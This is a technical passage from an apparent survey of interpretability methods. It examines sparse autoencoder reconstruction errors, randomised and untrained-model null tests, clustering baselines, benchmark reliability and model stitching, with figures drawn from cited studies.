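Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, made this comparison with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The SAEs had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. On 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, Gurnee replaced the activations at every position, one layer at a time, and measured KL divergence and loss. Depending on the layer, the SAE reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and the loss about 2 to 4 times as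 much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the KL ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. A smaller gap makes sense there because replacing an attention output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact.

The damage came from the reconstruction's direction rather than its length. The sparsity penalty tends to make features slightly too weak, which shortens the reconstruction, so Gurnee tested whether this shrinkage caused the damage. Rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length, without changing its direction, gave a KL divergence of almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the correct length made the damage slightly worse.

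When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the SAE's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice that of the random error. The gap therefore does not seem to come only from errors building up over a passage, which might happen because an SAE may repeat a mistake at many positions while the random errors are independent.

The results vary widely around these averages. For some individual tokens, Gurnee compared the layer 6 reconstruction with 500 random points. Some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and others did far more. The gap between reconstruction and random damage was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones, but tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers.

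### Why isotropic errors may be too easy a rival

Gurnee's random errors were isotropic, so every direction was equally likely. In n dimensions, the cosine between such an error and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small and 0.016 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a later layer detects a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with one direction. If the SAE's only mistake is omitting this concept, its error lies along that direction, and an error of length 1 lowers the dot product by 1. In GPT-2 small, a random error of length 1 typically changes the dot product by only about 0.036, and it has similarly small effects on many other concepts without erasing any of them.

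The total damage depends on how many directions the later layers use. For a small error δ, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$$

The matrix F describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. For random errors of length ε with covariance ε²C, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \approx \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(FC)$$

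Isotropic errors have C = I/n, so they are spread equally across the dimensions the model uses and those it ignores, which lowers the average damage. In the simplest case, the later layers respond equally to k dimensions and ignore the rest. An error within those k dimensions then does n/k times as much damage as an isotropic one. For GPT-2 small, that ratio is 2.2 if k is 349 and 4.5 if k is 171. An SAE could therefore produce the ratios in the experiment even if its errors were random within the dimensions that matter. Gurnee listed this among the possible explanations, and some commenters on the post thought it was the correct one.

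The bias could also run the other way. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which tests whether SAE features can stop a model from revealing personal information, raises the concern that isotropic errors are too harmful. They almost certainly push an activation away from the region where real activations lie, which might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the feature under test. The paper therefore adds a control that uses the directions of randomly chosen SAE features. Geometry alone doesn't show which bias is larger in a given model, so researchers have to measure it.

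### Errors shaped like real activations

Random errors make a fairer comparison if they vary most in the directions in which real activations vary most. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the model's activation towards them. These moves changed the output of GPT-2 small far more than isotropic ones did.

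But moving an activation x a fraction s of the way towards another activation t gives (1 − s)x + st, which also weakens everything that x contained. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by moving x along the difference between two activations unrelated to x. The table lists the directions they compared, where a stands for an artificial activation and r for a real one from another text.

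| Random error | Direction | Weakens the original activation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | any, with equal probability | no |
| Towards an artificial activation | a − x | yes |
| Towards a real activation | r − x | yes |
| Between two artificial activations | a₁ − a₂ | no |
| Between two real activations | r₁ − r₂ | no |

Over about 2 million tokens, directions that weaken x did more damage than those that don't. The differences in the last two rows had nearly the same effect as each other, and both did more damage than isotropic errors. Since the artificial activations share only their mean and covariance with the real ones, covariance seems to explain most of the extra damage that realistic errors do compared with isotropic ones.

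Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's comparison and confirmed that SAE reconstructions do much more damage than isotropic errors of the same size. The KL divergences were generally closer when they compared SAE reconstructions with the realistic errors. At layer 6 they were nearly the same for SAEs of various sparsities, but the match was less consistent at other layers. They summarized the result as showing that SAE errors are no longer pathologically large. Engels, Smith and Tegmark later wrote in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the effect "disappears", which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

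The reconstructions also look fairly normal in a related experiment from *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024). The researchers moved one activation step by step towards another and noted where the effect on the model grew fastest. This happened around step 41.1 when the target was a real activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE's reconstruction of that activation, and 52.5 when the target was random.

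Doing no worse than a realistic random error is still only a modest achievement, because it means that training has not steered the SAE's errors away from the directions that most affect the model's output. There is little reason to expect it to, since the reconstruction loss penalises errors of the same size equally in every direction.

### Sensitive directions

One commenter on Gurnee's post thought the excess damage might count in favour of SAEs. If a model stores many concepts in superposition, each active concept slightly disturbs the readings of the others, and the model must filter out these disturbances, for example by treating readings below a threshold as zero. An isotropic error changes every reading a little and stays below the threshold, but an error in the strength of a few real features is concentrated enough to cross it. An SAE that had found the right directions but got the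 strengths slightly wrong would therefore do more damage than a random error of the same size. Gurnee replied that, if this were right, nearly every reconstruction should be much worse than the random points, but many were not.

Some evidence supports a threshold of this kind. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated a real activation in a random direction, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from an artificial activation, the output began to change immediately. They also found that moves towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than moves towards an artificial one, but Heimersheim later became less confident in that result because both directions involve removing x.

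Sensitivity alone turned out to be a poor indicator of a real feature. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, every group of SAE feature directions affected the output more than isotropic directions did. Some groups also affected it more than the difference between two artificial activations did, while others affected it less, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, devised a better test, which compares each direction with mixtures of two directions. They rotate an activation towards a mixture and record the angle α at which the model leaves the plateau. If φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and α₁ and α₂ are the angles for the two pure directions, they fit an exponent p to

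$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p}=1$$

When p is 2, the model responds to the mixture as it does to the pure directions, once each is scaled by its own sensitivity. When p is above 2, the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect, so the pure directions have a special status. For equal parts of two equally sensitive directions, the mixture has to be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

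| Directions, at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between concepts, such as male and female | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| The most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| Averaged differences between random real activations | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The random differences share the covariance of real activations, so covariance does not explain the higher exponents of the SAE features. But the effect is small. At the median exponent for SAE features, an even mixture has to be about 3 per cent larger than a pure direction. The test also covered only 33 very active features of one SAE. The contrasts between concepts gave similar results in five other models, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not repeat the SAE test in those models. In preliminary attempts to find features by searching for high exponents, they also found directions that did not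 otherwise behave like features.

This makes the commenter's explanation more plausible but does not confirm it, because the experiment moved activations along single features and did not examine reconstruction errors. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that artificial activations assembled from SAE features lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. Even if individual SAE directions have a special effect on the model, a plausible-looking combination of them apparently does not always act like a normal activation.

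### What the errors contain

SAE errors can be partly predicted from the activation, unlike isotropic errors, which are independent of it. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it and tested the map on held-out activations. It predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear prediction of the error's squared length generally accounted for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in that length. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were also mostly the ones that a larger SAE reconstructed badly.

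An SAE's error can be predictable from the activation. For example, if an SAE left out ten dimensions of the activation and reproduced the rest perfectly, its error would be the part of the activation in those ten dimensions, which is an exact linear function of the activation.

Engels and colleagues call the unexplained part of the activations dark matter, and they model it as the sum of three things. Let the activation consist of sparse features with strengths w_i and directions y_i, plus a dense part D(x) that no small set of features can express. If the SAE learns imperfect versions of the first m features, marked with hats, then

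$$x-\hat{x} = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i \;+\; D(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le m}\big(w_i y_i-\hat{w}_i\hat{y}_i\big)$$

The first term contains the features that the SAE has not learned. The last is "introduced" error, which arises because the SAE distorts the features it has learned.

They can't observe the three terms separately, but they argue that the linearly predictable part of the error is mostly missing features and the dense part, and that the remainder is mostly introduced error. To check this, they used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations with known features, and added noise to imitate each source of error. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise that imitated it, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with its own noise. The method failed on artificial activations built from random vectors, so it relies on real features being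 arranged much as SAE features are.

Larger SAEs reduced the predictable part of the error, as would be expected if they were learning missing features. At a fixed number of active features, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. Choosing better feature strengths for each activation reduced the total error slightly but barely changed the unpredictable part.

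Leaving either part out of the reconstruction harms the model, even though the unpredictable part seems to contain fewer features. When Engels and colleagues added back only one part, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Missing computation or a product of training

The errors may contain steps of the model's computation that the SAE has missed, or they may merely reflect what the SAE's training rewards. In 2025, researchers looked for such steps in Gemma 2 2B with a task where the model has to choose a verb after a phrase like "The girls that the assistants hate", and the verb has to agree with "girls". On a scale where the intact model scores 1, replacing the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. Restoring about 25 important SAE features around layers 18 and 19 to their normal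 values raised it to roughly 0.8.

Much of what the errors contribute therefore seems to pass through features that later SAEs capture. The researchers suggested that the model builds these features over several layers, and that an SAE at any one layer leaves the partly built features in its error. The experiment fits that idea, but the results would have been much the same if the errors had contained ordinary features that the earlier SAEs failed to learn. Either way, the model was using something in the errors, at least for this task.

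There is also good evidence that training causes some of the errors. Gurnee notes that the signal for a token's position in GPT-2 small spans about 20 dimensions, so an SAE might need 20 active features to record where the token is. Under the sparsity penalty, the SAE can reach a lower training loss by leaving out some of that information. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which an SAE can leave a real feature in its errors even after training has reached an optimum. Roughly, the feature has to vary widely enough while the SAE features that overlap with it are inactive, and a stronger sparsity penalty makes this condition easier to meet.

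*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a change in training can remove part of the error. A few tokens have enormous activations, which models use to give attention a default target. These dominate the direction in which activations vary most. The paper removes that direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. With the same limit of 64 active features per token, reconstruction of the remaining activation improved, including on ordinary tokens. When the removed direction counted towards the limit, 68 to 80 per cent of the improvement remained in three models and 99.4 per cent in a fourth. The 50 top-ranked features also became much more reproducible in the models where they had been unstable.

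These findings are compatible with the evidence from the verb task. The training objective helps explain why the SAE leaves some information out, but the model can still use that information, as it does with position. Only the error that the SAE introduces is an artefact in the stronger sense of being absent from the original model. If Engels and colleagues are right about the unpredictable part, this introduced error is a substantial share of the total. The loss cannot distinguish introduced error from omitted information, because distorting a feature and omitting one both make predictions worse.

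### From errors to mechanism

Comparing an SAE's errors with realistic random errors of the same size is a good way to find the SAE errors that matter. If the SAE's errors do more damage than the random ones at some layer or on some kind of token, they fall in especially sensitive directions there, and a researcher should be wary of any explanation that relies on the SAE in those cases.

An SAE that changes the model's output less may still not have found the model's own features. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output probabilities. These had large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence, so they did much better than the random baseline. But Lee and Heimersheim point out that the basic version of these SAEs might preserve the output by sending the computation along a different path through the later layers.

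The control also does not test how a substitute produces its output. Two substitutes that produce the same outputs by different algorithms, as insertion sort and merge sort do, would get the same result. If a transcoder matched its MLP layer perfectly, the error ε would be zero, leaving nothing to compare.

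## Comparison with randomised substitutes and untrained models

Random errors test where a substitute's mistakes fall, but they leave the substitute unchanged. Researchers can also fix part of the substitute at random values and train only the rest, or train an ordinary substitute on a network with random weights. If the usual scores stay high, they can't depend on anything the randomised part would have learned.

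### The logic of a null test

Controls of this kind are null tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to track the people's emotions. The analysis checked so many places that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this. The paper recommends running the whole of an interpretability analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism in question, to see whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

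Suppose a researcher scores the real system and B randomised copies. If randomising makes no difference, the real system is equally likely to take any rank, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). Twenty copies are enough to bring that below 5 per cent.

What a tie means depends on what the researcher randomised:

| Random part | What can still learn | What a tie with the ordinary SAE shows |
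|---|---|---|
| The directions features write | when each feature is active | the score doesn't require learned writing directions |
| The directions features read | thresholds and writing directions | the score doesn't require learned reading directions |
| The model's weights | the whole SAE | the score doesn't require anything the model learned |

An ordinary SAE that only ties with the control may still have found the model's real features if the score doesn't measure them. Beating the control is also weak evidence, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls it a low bar. An SAE that does so has learned something that raises the score, but many incompatible substitutes could have done the same. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data and found similar loss scores but largely different features. All of those SAEs might have beaten a random control.

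### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built three controls of the first kind in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They had found on artificial data that SAEs could reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. In the frozen decoder, the directions that features write stay at random values, and the encoder learns when each feature should be active. In the frozen encoder, the directions that features read stay random, and training sets only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder, the writing directions can move, but each is pulled back after any training step that would leave its cosine similarity to its random start below 0.8.

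They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Each SAE had 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Besides explained variance, they measured three things:

- Interpretability. One language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate it. Guessing at random scores 0.5.
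- Probing. A classifier has to detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from the strength of a single feature or of five. Chance is again 0.5.
- Causal editing. The researcher swaps feature values between two tokens so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

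The paper's summary gives four pairs of scores, with the control first: 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These pairs don't all come from the same control. The probing score belongs to the frozen decoder and the other three to the soft-frozen decoder. The full results for one SAE design, with about 160 active features per token, look less even:

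| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control comes close to the trained SAE in every column. The soft-frozen decoder reconstructs and edits well but is poor at probing, where it keeps less than two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over chance with five features. The frozen decoder is the best of the three at probing and the worst at editing. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions using the covariance of real activations, so they are not entirely arbitrary. With uniformly drawn directions, its explained variance fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

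The trained SAEs usually scored higher than the controls. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and ran 30 significance tests for each score across the two models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing with one feature and 20 for causal editing. The word "match" in the paper's summary is therefore too strong. But the margins are small given how the control was made, and a reader who saw only its probing score of 0.69 would have had no reason to suspect that the control was partly random.

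The interpretability result needs careful reading because how easy a feature is to describe depends on when it is active, which the encoder determines. With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn, so a high score shows that a feature can have a clear trigger while writing a direction close to a random one. The frozen encoder tests interpretability more directly. Only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7, so the metric is sensitive to random triggers.

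Causal editing has a different problem, because an edit with no effect scores about 0.5. Such an edit fails to change the intended fact but leaves every other fact alone, and the score averages the two. This probably explains why one version of the frozen decoder on Llama 3 8B scored 0.485 even though its training failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500. The trained SAEs scored only 0.53 at that layer and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma. They barely edited anything in either case, so their tie with the random controls is little evidence either way. The comparison is informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the soft-frozen decoder edited as well as the trained SAE, but the fully frozen one did not do much better than an edit with no effect.

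Korznikov and colleagues also ran substitution tests, measuring cross-entropy loss and KL divergence with each SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation. The frozen decoder and frozen encoder did modestly worse than the trained SAEs. The soft-frozen decoder, a restricted version of a newer design, came close to a fully trained ReLU SAE and sometimes beat it, but the ReLU SAE is an older design that reconstructs activations less well. The frozen decoder's result is still striking, because this SAE misses over 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. But the measures follow SAEBench, whose zero-ablation reference makes large differences look small.

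### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

Three of the four headline scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, so a lot depends on how much it can learn. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and t a direction at right angles to it that the feature would ideally write. Training can move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

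which has length 1, a cosine of 0.8 with r and a cosine of 0.6 with t. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best match for t among 73,728 random directions would be about 0.09. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore far beyond anything that chance supplies.

Features can also combine to approximate t. If ten of them turn towards t from different starting points and are active together at equal strength, their shared parts add up to 6, while their random parts, which point in unrelated directions, add up to only about 2.5. The sum has a cosine of 0.92 with t. A soft-frozen decoder can thus write a learned direction quite accurately if it uses several features.

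A calculation by Korznikov and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. For any given target direction, the probability that even one of the 73,728 features starts with a cosine of at least 0.8 to it is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder can't align with meaningful features and must get its scores from skilful combinations of nearly random directions. The calculation does show that no single feature can reach an arbitrary target exactly, but a feature can carry a learned signal without reaching the target, as the example with a cosine of 0.6 shows.

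Their own tests with stricter limits support this reading:

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Largest cosine with a direction at right angles to it | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

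All four rows start from directions drawn uniformly at random. Letting each direction turn by just 18 degrees, as in the third row, raises explained variance from 0.430 to 0.691 and causal editing from 0.562 to 0.681, so the decoder evidently learns a great deal through small turns. Probing scores barely change from row to row, and the frozen decoder has the highest, so probing seems to depend very little on what the features write.

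Korznikov and colleagues used the soft-frozen decoder to test whether SAEs train lazily. A network trains lazily if it reduces its loss through small adjustments to its random starting weights, without moving them far enough to represent anything new. After 5 per cent of its training, one of their SAEs had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its writing directions were still close to where they had started. SAEs may therefore get most of their reconstruction accuracy from choosing well among many nearly random directions.

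This may be a fair description of early training, but it doesn't establish that a finished SAE is still close to its starting point. Imposing the limit of 0.8 lowered explained variance from 0.852 to 0.785, which wouldn't have happened if the trained SAE's directions had stayed within the limit anyway. Some directions must therefore leave the permitted region later in training, and the features that people study could be among them. Korznikov and colleagues say that they have not confirmed the mechanism, and they present the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

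### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

The other null test leaves the SAE alone and randomises the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models, an openly available family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE saw 100 million tokens and kept 32 features active per token. The underlying model came in five versions:

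| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Step 0 | all weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | all weights, redrawn with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | the same, except that the vectors for input and output tokens keep their trained values |
| Control | nothing in the weights, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector as input |

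To measure interpretability, they sampled 100 features per SAE and used a test called fuzzing. A language model reads a description of a feature and a text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The random versions' reconstruction scores were also generally much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The re-randomised versions matched the trained model best, perhaps because they keep the overall size of the trained weights, which the step 0 version does not. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the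 smallest models, where features from random weights were harder to describe.

The fuzzing score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter model, with only four active features per token. These SAEs had clearly lower explained variance and loss recovered, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

Loss recovered can't serve as a null test here. A model with random weights predicts text no better than chance, with or without the SAE, and zeroing its activations hardly makes its predictions worse. The formula then divides one number near zero by another, and Heap and colleagues accept the score only for the trained model. KL divergence would be easier to adapt, because even an untrained model has output probabilities that a substitute can preserve or distort. A substitution test on an untrained model is therefore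 possible in principle, and it would show how much of a high score comes from the architecture and the input alone.

### Features that recognise a single token

An SAE can find plenty of structure in an untrained transformer. Each token has its own starting vector, which remains part of the residual stream at every layer, and random weights don't destroy this information. If an activation is a sparse mixture of underlying vectors, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse mixture with the same strengths z but new directions. The control removes this structure by giving a token a different vector every time it appears, and the interpretability scores fall sharply.

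(Random layers may even add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network and found that the outputs were often easier to encode sparsely than the inputs. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.)

The examples in the paper fit this account, since features from the untrained models respond to single tokens such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Such SAE features are the easiest to describe and score, because the description only has to name the token. Several researchers made this point after the paper appeared. In one forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter argued that single-token features probably explained why the scores were so similar, and another expected well-trained features from random networks to be much worse than those from real language models.

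Bricken and colleagues had already tried the experiment on a one-layer model in 2023. Their SAE for the version with random weights found many single-token features. Its other features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and they could not make sense of these features. Heap and colleagues cite this as a case in which automated scores did distinguish trained from random weights. Another reader found the results less clear, because the scores were similar until single-token features were excluded.

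Heap and colleagues tested for the difference directly. For each feature they took the share p(v) of its total activation that falls on each token v, in the texts that activate it most, and computed the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and a feature that responds equally to eight has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers contain more abstract features. In the models with random weights, it tended to stay low. High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the control's features also have high entropy and make no sense. The trained models differed in having a group of features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores, meaning that these features responded to many different tokens in a way that a single description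 could capture.

The paper's claims have narrowed over time. It was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its authors presented a later version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, under a title that identifies the metrics as the problem. In that version, they state explicitly that they do not claim SAEs miss what trained transformers have learned. A fairly crude measure could reveal a difference that the averages hid.

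An untrained network has learned nothing, but it still computes something, and an SAE that finds token features in it may be describing it correctly. This matters more for transcoders, which neither team tested. An MLP layer with random weights turns inputs into outputs by definite steps, which a transcoder could imitate well or badly. A random network is therefore an ordinary test case for whether a substitute computes the way the network does. A good score on it would be misleading only if someone treated it as evidence that the network had learned something interesting.

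### Clustering and principal components

Some simple methods, such as k-means clustering, have no random parts but also don't try to find a network's features. K-means divides the activations into a fixed number of groups and replaces each activation with the average of its group. This amounts to an SAE in which exactly one feature is active at a time. If k-means reconstructed activations as well as an SAE does, the SAE's good reconstruction would not be evidence that activations are sums of many sparse features.

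In a weekend experiment on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, an interpretability researcher compared k-means clustering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). With about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters, k-means explained between 72 and 87 per cent of the variance in the activations. This was comparable to SAEs of the basic design, though better designs often exceeded 90 per cent. The researcher had first reported up to 90 per cent for k-means, but revised the figures after readers found that explained variance was defined differently for the SAE scores. On GPT-2 small, another researcher got about 87 per cent from 3,072 clusters and 95 per cent from an SAE with 32 active features.

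It is surprising that clustering does so well. Naming one of 16,384 clusters takes 14 bits of information. If the activations were spread evenly over all 512 dimensions of this model, following a normal distribution, information theory says that 14 bits could explain at most

$$1-2^{-2\times 14/512}\approx 0.04$$

or 4 per cent of the variation in new data. Real activations must be very unevenly spread. They may form tight groups, for example around particular tokens, or most of their variation may lie in a few directions. Either would make them easy to compress, with or without superposition.

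Principal component analysis (PCA) relies on the second possibility. It finds the fixed set of directions that accounts for as much of the variation as possible and uses all of them for every activation, so its components are not sparse features. When the same researcher applied PCA and then clustering, the combination did about as well as basic SAEs with a similar number of active features.

The researcher took these results as evidence neither for SAEs nor against them. The SAEs in the comparison were small, and the experiment measured only reconstruction. SAEs might have a larger lead in a substitution test, because a cluster's average can be close to an activation and still lack the details that the next prediction depends on. But a method that sorts activations into bins can also reach an explained variance of 0.80, so that score is weaker evidence of a substantial discovery than a comparison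 with zero would suggest.

### When two substitutes score the same

Much of this evidence consists of ties or near-ties, and a tie can simply mean that the measurement is too coarse. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how coarse by running SAEBench evaluations five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have standard deviation s, two single runs have to differ by about

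$$|\Delta|^{*} = 2.78\,s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.9\,s$$

before the difference is reliable at the usual 95 per cent level. For probing with one feature, the threshold was 0.035. The headline gap in probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, so a single run of each could not have established it.

Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, and their standard deviations give a rough 95 per cent interval of −0.03 to 0.08 for the true gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder. The frozen decoder might be slightly better, or the trained SAE might be better by more than a third of its advantage over chance. To show that the two are equal, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger, which was not done in either null test.

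More data doesn't help if the score has reached its ceiling. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations, where the true features are known. With 16 features per classifier, nearly all the SAEs scored above 0.99 for detecting single features, so probing scores barely distinguished the best SAEs from the worst, even though their average cosine similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

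Some scores can rank substitutes in the wrong order. On the SAEBench test that switches off features to remove a misleading cue, a perfect set of features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features switched off, scores on this test tended to fall as the true quality of the SAE rose. The sharp fall in this score after pruning is too large to be noise, but Chanin's results make it less certain that the features had become worse.

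A newer, better version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five, and its threshold for one feature is 0.004, about a ninth of the old one. It separated SAEs of very different designs well but had trouble with variants of the same design. Chanin compared four such variants, with three training runs each, and found differences clearly greater than chance on only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, on which the random controls had also done clearly worse than trained SAEs.

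## Substitutes trained on the model's output loss

Ordinary SAEs and transcoders learn to reproduce an activation or a layer's output. A researcher can instead train the substitute to make the model's final output correct. This usually improves the score in a substitution test, but it also leaves the substitute freer to differ from the original activations, because a network can produce the same output from many different activations.

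### Model stitching

Much of the evidence about this choice comes from model stitching, a technique for comparing two networks. The researcher takes the first i layers of a network f and the layers of a network g that come after layer j, freezes both, and trains a map T to join them:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

If the stitched network h performs g's task about as well as g does, researchers usually conclude that the two layers represent similar information. T is normally affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so it can rearrange information but can't do much computing of its own. (With an unrestricted map the test would mean little, because T could work out the answer and then pass g any activation that leads to it.)

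In these terms, an SAE is a stitching map that joins a model to itself, with a sparse code in the middle.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguished two ways of finding T. Task loss matching minimises the error in the final answer, and direct matching minimises the distance from g's own activation:

$$\text{task loss matching:}\quad \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big)\Big]$$

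$$\text{direct matching:}\quad \min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\big\|$$

Here y is the correct label or, in some versions, g's own output. Under task loss matching, any activation is acceptable as long as the rest of g turns it into y. Direct matching has one correct target activation for each input, regardless of what the rest of g does with it. With an affine map, direct matching is a least-squares problem that can be solved in one step.

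Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. On one standard architecture, task loss matching kept almost all of the accuracy. Direct matching did considerably worse and failed completely at several layers. Task loss matching is therefore the better method for someone who only wants a stitched network that works.

### Layers that don't match themselves

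Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, checked whether task loss matching also measures similarity. They trained ten ResNet-18s (convolutional networks with eight blocks) and ten small twelve-block vision transformers to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Within each network, they stitched every layer to itself and to every other layer, and took the stitched network's accuracy as the similarity of the two layers. Any sensible measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself.

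They also stitched between different networks of the same type, where the layer at the same depth should be the best match. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method picked that layer.

| | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, different networks | Transformer, different networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75 | 24.17 | 35.28 | 10.00 |
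| Direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.39 | 11.85 |
| Guessing at random | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Within a single network, task loss matching picked the right layer in 51 of 80 cases for the ResNets and 29 of 120 for the transformers. This is odd because every run started from the direct matching solution, which is already correct for a layer joined to itself (it leaves the activation unchanged), and training then moved away from it.

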